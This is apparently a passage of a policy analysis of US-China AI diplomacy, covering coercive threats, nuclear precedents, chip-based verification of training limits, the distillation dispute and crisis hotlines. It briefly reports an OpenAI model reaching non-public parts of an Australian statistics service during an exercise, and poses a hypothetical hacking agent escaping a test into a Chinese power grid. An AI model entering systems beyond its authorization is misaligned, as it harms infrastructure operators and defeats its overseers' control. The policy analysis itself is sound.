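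The agreement also required very little of either government. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), they committed only to exchange views, meet again by November and open the channel. Neither had to disclose the location of a data center or admit an inspector, so the summit did not test whether threats make openness too dangerous. Fear of an attack could even make an incident channel more attractive, because each government would want a quick way to learn whether a failure was an accident or sabotage.

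Openness did come up that week, and the main objection to it was about protecting a lead in AI, not about strikes. On September 20 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called for moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers, according to Boston 25 News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system* (2026). Six days later Trump told reporters that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists technology competition among the difficult questions the leaders left unresolved.

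So the summit suggests that a think tank can discuss strikes without preventing a modest agreement. It doesn't show how Beijing would respond if an American president said the same thing. Nuclear history provides better evidence about official threats.

### American plans against China's bomb, 1963–64

China has been the target of such planning before. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) describes how the Kennedy and Johnson administrations responded to China's effort to build a nuclear weapon. Kennedy and his top advisers considered bombing China's nuclear sites or sending paramilitary teams to destroy them, and his aides discussed military action with senior officials from Taiwan (National Security Archive, 2001).

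In July 1963 Averell Harriman was in Moscow to negotiate a ban on most nuclear tests. President Kennedy told him to find out whether the Soviet Union would act against China's nuclear program or accept American action against it. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, did not take up the suggestion. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy had a military strike in mind.

The debate continued under Lyndon Johnson in 1964. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff studied options that included American nuclear weapons, and the CIA planned covert action against the test site at Lop Nor, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Considered '64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*.

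A State Department study argued against the idea, concluding that a Chinese bomb would leave the huge American military advantage intact and that "present policies require no change". The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) recounts that Secretary of State Dean Rusk received the study favorably. China tested its first bomb on October 16, 1964.

The episode produced no delay and no talks with Beijing. It is a poor test of coercion, because Washington never turned its plans into a threat with terms attached. But it does show how much beliefs about a technology's power matter. American officials could accept a Chinese bomb once they decided that it would not overturn the balance of power. Officials who thought AGI would bring lasting dominance would find a Chinese AGI harder to accept.

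The State Department also understood why China wanted the bomb. An October 1963 study, cited by the National Security Archive, noted the bomb's "direct military value" to China as a deterrent against attack on its territory. An open American threat would have given China more reason to want that deterrent.

### Soviet threats in 1969

The Soviet Union threatened China with some success. In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed island in the Ussuri River. Moscow wanted talks about the border, but Beijing put them off. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010) treats the crisis as a case of nuclear coercion.

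That summer Soviet officials began asking other governments how they would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. Some American officials speculated that such an attack was coming, according to documents published by the National Security Archive. China's leaders took the danger seriously once they learned of the Soviet inquiries, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023) explains. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met Zhou Enlai at Beijing's airport in September, and formal negotiations opened in October.

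This is the strongest evidence for the view that threats get rivals to negotiate. But the threat also made Chinese leaders suspect that the talks might be cover for a surprise attack. In October they left the capital and put the country's nuclear forces on full alert for the only time in its history.

The talks calmed the crisis but did not settle the border for more than a decade. China's nuclear program did not slow down either, and China tested two more weapons that September. Moscow was also worse off, because fear of the Soviet Union helped drive Mao toward Nixon.

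The Soviet demand was modest, which probably helped. Moscow asked Beijing to talk about a border, and China could agree without giving up its weapons or admitting inspectors. If the United States used a threat to try to stop a Chinese AI project, it would be asking for much more.

### Osirak, 1981

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built nuclear reactor outside Baghdad. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. Although the two countries were not negotiating, the attack shows how a strike can change a government's priorities.

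In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources that became available after 2003 and found that the attack had mixed effects. Before it, Iraq had been drifting toward the ability to make a bomb without a firm commitment to building one. Afterward, Saddam Hussein set up a secret weapons program. Without the reactor, Iraqi scientists had to enrich uranium, which was slower and more difficult, and they wasted a lot of effort. Even so, ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

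Defenders of the strike can reply that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and that the war and the inspections that followed ended the program. This is a fair point about the value of delay, but the delay led to a good outcome partly because Iraq's disastrous decision to invade gave other countries a reason to defeat it. International inspectors also visited Iraq's declared sites throughout the 1980s without detecting the secret program.

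### Iran, 2025–26

The attacks on Iran are the closest parallel to the dispute over AI because they interrupted a negotiation. In March 2025 Trump threatened to bomb Iran if it refused a nuclear deal, and talks began the next month. The threat probably helped start the talks, though sanctions and recent military losses also gave Iran reasons to negotiate.

After five rounds of talks, the United States and Iran planned to meet again in Oman on June 15. Israel attacked Iran on June 13, the meeting did not take place, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on June 22.

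The bombing badly damaged Iran's main enrichment plants, so it almost certainly caused some delay. It also left outsiders knowing much less about the program. In July Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, accusing its director of helping to justify the attack. Inspectors could no longer confirm the location of more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. Without inspections, nobody outside Iran could be sure whether it had secretly sped up its work.

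The strikes were supposed to ensure that Iran could never have a nuclear weapon, but they did not settle the dispute. By March 2026 the United States and Iran were fighting again, and CSIS's *Trump-Xi 2026 Summits* (2026) lists the war among the topics expected at the September summit. At that summit, fifteen months after the strikes, Trump and Xi agreed that Iran could never have a nuclear weapon.

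### Who speaks, what they offer and what the target can hide

These cases are few, and none involved a technology like AI, but they suggest that the effect of a threat depends heavily on who makes it. A think tank can frighten a foreign government but can't offer terms or call off an attack. People outside government who talk about strikes can therefore do some of the damage of a threat without gaining any of its bargaining value.

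That damage should be small if the foreign government interprets a report like Stokes's sensibly. Suppose Chinese officials initially put the probability that hawks control Washington at 0.4. Think tanks publish alarming ideas under every administration, so assume such a report would appear with probability 0.9 if hawks were in control and 0.7 otherwise. Reading it should then raise the officials' estimate only to 0.46.

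If hawks would threaten to bomb Chinese data centers with a probability of 0.6 and others with a probability of 0.1, such a threat from the president would raise China's estimate of the probability that he is a hawk to 0.8. If only non-hawks would honor a deal, Chinese trust falls to 0.54 after the report but to 0.2 after the president's threat. Early detection of cheating lowered the trust needed for a deal to 0.33, so a deal would still be possible after the report. After the threat, it would be possible only if the threat also made racing much less attractive. Global Times tried to blur the distinction between a think tank's report and a president's threat by linking CNAS to the White House, whereas Guancha kept them separate.

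A threat must also give its target a believable way out. Thomas Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat to shoot someone who takes another step works only if that person expects to be safe after stopping. In the earlier algebra, a threat of sabotage had to add damage of just over 2 when stopping brought an agreement worth 4. If the target sees only an even chance that the other side will honor the agreement, the damage must be just over 6. Moscow gave Beijing a way out in 1969, but Iran was bombed while another round of talks was scheduled. Chinese officials have good reason to remember that when an American offers them a choice between negotiation and sabotage.

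The target's ability to protect or hide its program matters just as much. Iraq lost one reactor and moved to a method easier to conceal. China has far more money, engineers and territory than Iraq had. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators already say that American curbs will only push Chinese firms toward self-sufficiency. The largest data centers are hard to hide, which gives threats against AI some force for now. But a threat made years before an attack gives China time to spread its chips among smaller or military sites. The United States would then know less about Chinese AI and would need inspections, which its threat would have made harder to get.

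## Why many officials think an AI agreement would be futile

Many American officials doubt that inspections could catch China cheating on an AI agreement. Before the September summit, the Los Angeles Times reported that top members of Trump's team questioned whether anyone could enforce or verify a deal. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said in September that "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). Skeptics also argue that China breaks its promises and would use talks to get chips. They add that neither government can bind its companies and that the next leader could undo any deal.

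### What inspectors could check

*AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, contrasts AI with warships. Naval treaties could limit tonnage, but counting a model's parameters does not reveal what it can do. A research program that obeys a treaty may also look identical to one that breaks it.

Most verification researchers would count chips instead. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of chips, and very few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them, and three firms make the memory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that governments could therefore track every new chip from the factory to a monitored data center. Finding chips that companies have already sold is harder.

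| To check | Possible now | Pilot or design |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centers | Satellite images, permits, company records | Better detection of small sites |
| Power use | Electricity records, if the host country shares them | Sensors that match power use to declared work |
| Chip location | Inspections, video tours, shipping records | Routine timing checks on every chip |
| Declared training runs | Interviews, whistleblowers | Re-running samples of the work, network taps, secure logs on chips |
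| Algorithmic progress | Interviews, whistleblowers, spying | Monitoring where researchers work |
| Hidden sites | Spying, tracing chip sales | Combining several kinds of detection |

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that large data centers are easy to find because their cooling equipment is hard to hide. Satellites can reliably spot sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The cooling units for 1,000 chips look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Small data centers are also hard to pick out in electricity records because they blend in with millions of other businesses. Data centers draw a steady load day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories.

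Failing to detect 10,000 chips would matter more under some agreements than under others. Four proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would cap training runs at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ computing operations. If each H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 percent of its peak, 10,000 of them would exceed the strictest cap in three days but would need eight years to exceed the loosest. Sacks's claim is therefore much stronger against a strict cap than against a loose one.

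Finding a data center does not reveal who is using it. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that AI companies' deals to rent computing power are sometimes secret.

Inspectors can also visit a site and count the chips, but cheaters have tried to fool them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the indictment of three men linked to the American server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men smuggled servers to China and showed inspectors dummy machines with copied labels and serial numbers. One allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

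Another method is to have a trusted server send a chip a message and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometers away. A cheater can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it arrive sooner. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a working test of this kind on rented chips, and Avellar and Grunewald think regulators could use such checks within about a year. However, Scher and Thiergart point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

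It is much harder to check what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Governments could start using these with little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work. The other three use security features in chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors such as power meters. Cheaters could probably get around these until engineers have developed and tested them much further.

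Under one design, each country would keep records of the work its chips had done. Inspectors would re-run a random sample and confirm that the declared work accounted for nearly all the available computing time, leaving too little for a secret training run. If a country falsified 1 percent of its records, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one false record. But the inspectors would have to recognize it as false, and they would need a data center that both governments trusted with their secrets. Scher and Thiergart call that "a tall order" and expect most verification methods to require years of research.

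Some of that research has begun. Amodo, a hardware firm with a commercial interest in verification, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot system to re-run AI work on a rack of Nvidia H200s. A system that works on one rack may not work on 100,000 chips. The startup Lucid Computing is testing other methods against a government-funded team that tries to defeat them.

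Algorithmic progress is the most serious long-term problem because inspectors cannot measure it. Better methods let developers do more with the same chips, so a cap that is safe today may soon be too high. If efficiency tripled every year, a training run that takes 10²⁵ operations now would take about 10²⁴ in two years, and inspectors would have to look for much smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart also warn that several groups of about 5,000 chips could work together on one large training run.

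A government might also hide a large data center. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody could rule out a hidden one with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that repairs would be a major problem under the sea, and that an old mine would be easier to use and an ordinary industrial building easier still. On current trends, the largest training run in two years could use the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s. A hidden site with 100,000 would be far too small to win an open race, but it could slowly pull ahead if everyone else had stopped.

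Some Chinese scholars also want verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, examines how the two countries could turn safety goals into claims that outsiders can check. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University argues that cryptography can prove some facts about a model without revealing its weights or data. Neither work commits Beijing to anything, but American officials could ask their Chinese counterparts what they think of these ideas.

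### The 2015 promise on cyber theft

The closest precedent for an AI agreement is a promise Xi Jinping and Barack Obama made on September 25, 2015, that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking to help its own companies. The promise did not cover spying for national security. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking in 2014 and was threatening sanctions before the two leaders met.

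Commercial hacking did decline for a time. In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), the security company FireEye examined 262 break-ins by 72 groups with suspected links to China and found that break-ins had fallen sharply. But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. FireEye attributed it partly to Xi's military reforms and American pressure. Some hackers may also have become better at avoiding detection.

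By late 2018 US officials were saying China had broken its word. Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said in November that Chinese hacking had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. The next month the Justice Department charged two men with stealing business secrets in a hacking campaign, allegedly in association with the Ministry of State Security. Beijing denied the accusations. By then the two countries were in a trade war, which may have given China less reason to limit its hacking.

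Hawks are right that the promise did not last. But it was backed by a threat of sanctions and covered a narrow kind of behavior, and victims and security companies could look for violations without Beijing's permission. An AI agreement with similar features might also work for a while. Its limits would have to be clearer, though, because outsiders often cannot tell whether a hacker stole a design for an army or for a company.

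At the same summit, Xi said that China did not intend to militarize the Spratly Islands, but it later installed missiles there. McGuire also considers China's arms control record poor, and notes that leading Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. These are good reasons not to rely on Beijing's word alone.

R Street's historical examples involve other countries. Japan's exit from the naval treaties, which R Street says left the other members at a disadvantage, is not very convincing, because Japan gave two years' notice and the United States had not built all the ships the treaties allowed. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is better evidence, because the Soviet Union secretly built a huge weapons program after joining. But that treaty had no inspectors, so it shows the danger of an agreement without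 verification.

### The quarrel over distillation

Distillation is now the Americans' main example of Chinese bad faith in AI. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and described distillation as the core of the companies' strategy.

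This advisory alleges that the companies avoided detection by sending requests through middlemen called "transfer stations", sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switching to another route when an American company blocked them. It also says MiniMax tried to make Anthropic's coding tool act as if it were a MiniMax product.

The advisory says DeepSeek carried out the distillation between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of copied models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. This inconsistency makes the advisory easier for Beijing to dismiss, though it does not disprove the main charge.

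China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. According to Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, the ministry described distillation as a common practice, said that American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and accused Washington of using its security agencies to protect private businesses. The charge of a double standard has some basis, since Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's outputs, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

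OpenAI and Anthropic restrict distillation in their terms of use, but it is not illegal, and no agreement between the two governments forbids it. The dispute therefore cannot show whether China would keep a promise about AI, though it does show that Chinese companies will work hard to get around rules they never accepted as fair, and that Beijing has not stopped them.

NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* reports that US officials raised the subject with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The regulators said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitment. Since then, Chinese developers have asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organized copying, which suggests they would pay attention if Beijing set a clear limit.

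Two other facts make a compromise harder. Chinese military researchers have also trained systems on the outputs of American models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), so Washington cannot treat distillation as a purely commercial problem. The September advisory recommended that American companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, which gives Chinese users an official reason to wonder whether an American model is deliberately misleading them.

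### Would talks lead to concessions on chips?

McGuire believes that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get American technology, and Chinese delegates did press for looser export controls in Geneva in 2024. But events since then do not suggest that talks lead Washington to make concessions. In December 2025, after a year without official AI talks, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. He tightened the rules in November 2026, during a dialogue.

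Most experts who favor talks also want to keep chips out of them. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment rejects any deal that would trade chips for safety promises. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) agree, and they also oppose the United States using the talks to make China restrict its open-source models.

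Domino Theory reports that some experts disagree. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider looser chip controls in exchange for a safety pact, since the controls did not stop China from building powerful AI. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, warns that tighter controls make technical talks harder. But if Washington loosened controls in exchange for a pact and China later broke it, China could keep the chips.

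### Binding companies and future leaders

Neither country's rules are yet strong enough to carry out an ambitious agreement. Chinese regulators can inspect a model's training data and algorithms, but their binding rules mainly cover services offered to the public. China's updated safety framework lists self-improvement and escape from test environments as risks, but it is only guidance, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. The framework gives no outside evaluator the right to follow a model's training.

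Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, promising steps including internal controls and outside audits. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no enforceable federal requirements (IANS, *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*).

Still, both governments can act forcefully when they want to. On June 12 Washington used an export-control order to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and the company withdrew Fable from the public. In 2020 Chinese regulators halted the stock-market debut of the financial company Ant Group two days before it was due. Stopping a public release is easier than monitoring secret research, but these cases suggest that a lack of political will is a bigger obstacle than a lack of power.

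Political will can also disappear after an election. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office. In 2018, he withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement, which China had also signed, even though inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. Chinese officials can point out that Iran accepted inspections and still lost the benefits of the deal.

Beijing complains about American behavior during negotiations too. In September 2025, two weeks after trade talks in Madrid, the Commerce Department extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. China accused Washington of damaging the talks and announced sweeping controls on rare earths. The United States suspended the rule that November. After this, Chinese officials might reasonably ask whether an agreement with one American department would restrain the others.

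A treaty approved by the Senate would be harder to undo politically, but it could still end. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses lasted three decades before George W. Bush gave six months' notice and withdrew. Six months' notice would be less useful in AI, because McGuire estimates that the hacking abilities of models double every four months. A country that had only paused its work could also restart its data centers almost immediately. A temporary agreement might still be worthwhile if it gave researchers a few years to make AI safer, as long as neither side fell far behind when it ended.

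### When failure confirms the forecast

Reactive devaluation, the bias against an adversary's proposals, can make talks fail even when the offer is good. The psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger described it in *Barriers to Conflict Resolution* (1991). In one experiment, American pedestrians judged a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. Among those told that Ronald Reagan had proposed it, 90 percent thought it favored the United States or treated both sides equally, compared with 44 percent of those told that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had proposed it.

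In another study, Stanford students valued an offer less once the university was willing to make it. The students wanted Stanford to sell its shares in companies that did business in South Africa under apartheid, and they compared two compromises, an immediate partial sale and a full sale later if apartheid continued. When they heard that the university was about to choose the later sale, 85 percent called the partial sale the bigger concession, but only 40 percent did when they heard that it was about to choose the partial sale.

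Some suspicion of a rival's offer is sensible, because rivals seldom propose something that would hurt them. But in a 2002 study by Ifat Maoz and colleagues, Israeli Jews rated an actual Israeli peace proposal lower when they believed Palestinians had written it, even though they could read the terms. American officials might react the same way if Beijing offered to restrict its open-weight models, a concession many of them now want.

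Believing that talks are futile can also make them fail. A government that expects nothing from talks may send people who cannot negotiate, make a vague offer and treat the refusal as proof that it was right. In 2026 American officials hoped for dedicated AI talks but had to settle for a place on the agenda of a trade meeting, according to ChinaTechNews.com. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that Beijing had announced the AI dialogue as a formal outcome of the May summit, while Washington had issued no matching statement.

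A government learns little from failed talks unless it tried to make them succeed, and if it mistakes half-hearted talks for serious ones, it may underestimate its rival's sincerity. Suppose, for illustration, that officials see a 40 percent chance that their rival sincerely wants a deal. With a sincere rival, each round of serious talks would succeed 30 percent of the time and each half-hearted round only 2 percent of the time. Talks with an insincere rival would never succeed. After three half-hearted rounds fail, the officials should still see a 39 percent chance that the rival is sincere. If they mistake those rounds for serious attempts, their estimate falls to 19 percent.

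If governments refuse to fund verification research because they think cheating is impossible to detect, methods for verifying an agreement will stay unready. In a public letter of July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support such research. Funding it would not commit Washington to a deal, and would help show whether Sacks is right.

### Binding limits and ordinary talks

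Many people who consider a binding agreement futile still want talks with China. McGuire would hold a narrow safety dialogue now and seek binding limits later, once tighter export controls had increased the American lead. He thinks the talks could build relationships but would not change Beijing's mind. R Street supports crisis channels and voluntary norms but opposes any enforceable limit on American AI.

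MacCarthy and Schonander want something even more modest, with experts from the two governments regularly comparing ways of testing models and reducing specific dangers, such as the use of models in cyberattacks or in building biological weapons. Neither side would make its own safety work conditional on the other's. Singer also wants to start with testing, and sees a better chance of success than in 2024 because Chinese researchers have begun to study extreme risks. Shanghai AI Lab's tests, for example, gave results that an Anthropic cofounder considered similar to his company's.

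Exchanges like these need far less trust than a limit on training. If each government gained 1 when both shared a testing method and lost 0.1 when only it shared, the trust threshold would be only 0.09. The loss would be larger if the exchange revealed how to make a model more dangerous, so Singer would exclude specialist biological knowledge and the techniques testers use to extract sensitive information.

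R Street worries that such conversations could gradually turn into limits that only the United States obeys. It also objects to the Treasury Department's leading role because it fears that financial officials would want an agreement they could announce at a summit. MacCarthy and Schonander do not want a treaty either, but they leave open the possibility of red lines and restrictions on releasing models once the two governments have built some trust.

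## Steps that could build trust while hawks hold office

Governments can compare ways of testing AI models without trusting each other much, but doing so may not build much trust, because a government that meant to cheat on a later agreement could also take part. To find out whether a rival is sincere, a government has to look for steps that a cheat would avoid.

### Costly signals and small concessions

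Andrew Kydd calls such steps costly signals. An insincere government can promise to keep AI under human control as easily as a sincere one, so both will, and the promise should not change anyone's mind.

To build trust, a gesture must also hurt a cheat more than it hurts a sincere government. In the earlier examples, a mutual race was worth 2 and mutual restraint was worth 4, so a sincere government gains 2 if its rival comes to trust it and both hold back. A government with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma gains 3, because it can race alone, which is worth 5, while its trusting rival holds back. The cheat would therefore accept a larger loss to win trust, so a gesture that hurts both kinds of government equally can't prove sincerity. An honest government might lose 1 in secrecy by opening a data center to inspectors, while a government hiding a forbidden project there might lose 4.

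Kydd's main example is Mikhail Gorbachev. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. In 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return. A leader who planned to invade Western Europe would have wanted to keep those troops. Some senior officials in the new Bush administration still suspected a trick well into 1989.

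The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a gentler method in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). One side announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule and invites, but does not require, the other to reply in kind. If the rival does so, the next concession is larger. If the rival takes advantage, the first side responds firmly and then tries again. A hawk could accept this plan because the first side always keeps enough weapons to survive if it has misjudged its rival.

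President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did the same. Soviet newspapers printed the speech, and within two months the two governments had agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban. The speech may deserve only part of the credit, because the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened both leaders and the United States had just finished a long series of tests, so it gave up little by stopping.

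Kydd doubts that small concessions prove much. Suppose a government thinks there is a 40 percent chance that its rival is sincere, and will hold back only if that estimate rises to 67 percent. If a sincere rival is twice as likely as an insincere one to take each step, two steps are enough. If a sincere rival is only 25 percent more likely to take each step, the government needs to see five. But this calculation assumes that each step is independent evidence, and a patient, insincere rival could take all five to appear sincere.

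George Chen, a consultant quoted by Ng, suggested at the Shenzhen summit that the two governments start with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, to show results and build trust. Farm trade may improve relations, but it provides almost no evidence about whether either government would cheat on an AI agreement.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Besides the AI dialogue and the incident channel, the two governments promised in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has since described two more results, but Beijing has not confirmed either in the same terms.

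| Measure | American account | Chinese account | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Exchange of views on risks and benefits | The same | Who attends and what they may decide |
| Incident channel | A channel for incidents; Bessent adds prompt notice of serious ones | A channel for incidents | Who staffs it, what triggers an alert, what follows |
| Testing practices | Bessent "expects" an exchange | Not on China's public list | Whether Beijing agreed, and what each side would share |
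| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's television interview | Xi wants all AI under human control | Which decisions count, and how anyone would check |

The two governments describe the channel in nearly the same words but have not publicly settled the practical questions. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI or a market crash. Bessent's version covers serious incidents involving a government's own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). That would exclude a market crash, and perhaps a model that criminals had stolen and changed.

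The testing exchange is even less certain. The Straits Times reported that in his November 10 speech, Bessent said only that he expected it, along with an exchange on keeping human judgment in command. China's public summary of the dialogue mentioned neither subject.

Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding in several ways in a single interview. In AsiaOne's account, he first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The stricter wording could cover automatic defense against incoming missiles, while the looser one might cover only the start of an attack. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) attributes neither version to Xi.

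Even the strict version of the understanding would let a tired officer approve whatever a machine recommended. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions. He warned that without defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine. An insincere government could accept the current understanding without giving anything up. A list of the decisions each military reserves for people, with some account of how it trains them to overrule a machine, would be harder to fake.

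### Did the November talks add anything?

Neither government appears to have published any results by December 5 from the AI dialogue that UDN had reported for November 27.

Trade officials have announced their meetings more quickly. China's commerce ministry disclosed the first video meeting of the new Board of Trade within six days. The board's farm group met in Beijing on November 23 and 24, and the ministry described the meeting the next day, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*. The silence about AI meetings suggests that officials had no result they wanted to announce, though they may still have met, since AI is more sensitive than farm trade.

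In Shenzhen, the presidents also agreed to draw up an action plan for "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". It is unclear whether the plan will cover AI, and the phrase is ambiguous. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of the May summit and found that Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine. Liu called this "a mutually useful ambiguity". The ambiguity is useful for holding summits, but an incident channel requires both governments to agree on what an alert means.

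### One alert, from detection to reply

During an internal exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model got into parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service that were closed to the public. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, asked what would happen if AI agents entered sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure instead. Neither government has a clear way to assure the other that no attack is under way.

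Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent's hacking skills on a Friday night, and the agent escapes into the control network of a Chinese power company.

1. **Detection.** Engineers notice strange traffic on Saturday morning. They know that the agent got out, but not where it went.
2. **Report.** The company has to tell Washington. Its lawyers may prefer to wait, especially since the government used export controls in June to restrict Anthropic's models.
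3. **Decision.** Officials have to agree that the escape is serious enough to report. Intelligence officers may object that a warning would reveal how they watch Chinese networks.
4. **Delivery.** Somebody in Beijing has to pick up, understand the message and have permission to pass it to the power company.
5. **Checking.** Chinese engineers find American software inside the grid. Only in August, their foreign ministry accused Washington of planting tools there for large-scale attacks.
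6. **Reply.** If Beijing confirms the break-in, it tells Washington which defenses failed. If it stays silent, Washington has to guess whether retaliation is coming.

Suspicion could stop the process at any point after detection, but it is most dangerous once Chinese engineers start checking. Suppose that Chinese officials who found such an intrusion would see a 30 percent chance that it was an accident. What an alert does to that estimate depends on when it arrives and what it contains:

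| Message from Washington | Chance of sending it after an accident | Chance of sending it during sabotage | China's new estimate of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| An apology after China finds the agent | 95% | 90% | 31% |
| A warning before China finds it | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| An early warning with the means to remove the agent | 60% | 2% | 93% |

These numbers are invented, but the order should hold. Anyone whose break-in was discovered would call it an accident, whether or not it was. A saboteur would be unlikely to give Chinese engineers the network addresses, activity logs and access codes they needed to shut the operation down, so a warning that included them would be stronger evidence of an accident than the claim alone.

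Alerting China would give it details of an American agent's methods, which many hawks would resist. The two governments could agree beforehand on what an alert has to contain. They could also agree on a quick acknowledgment that admits no damage, so that Beijing could reply before deciding what to disclose.

### The record of the hotlines

The United States and China set up a direct line between their presidents in 1998. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the US government blamed an outdated map. President Bill Clinton tried to call President Jiang Zemin to apologize, but Jiang did not take the call for several days. Many people in China still believe the attack was deliberate.

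In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and made an emergency landing on Hainan island. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach someone in Beijing who would talk to them. Kurt Campbell, Biden's Indo-Pacific coordinator, later complained that American hotline calls had gone unanswered for hours.

The two defense ministries added their own telephone link in 2008, though officials usually have to arrange calls in advance. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart that day, and Beijing refused. It had cut off several military channels the previous August to protest House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

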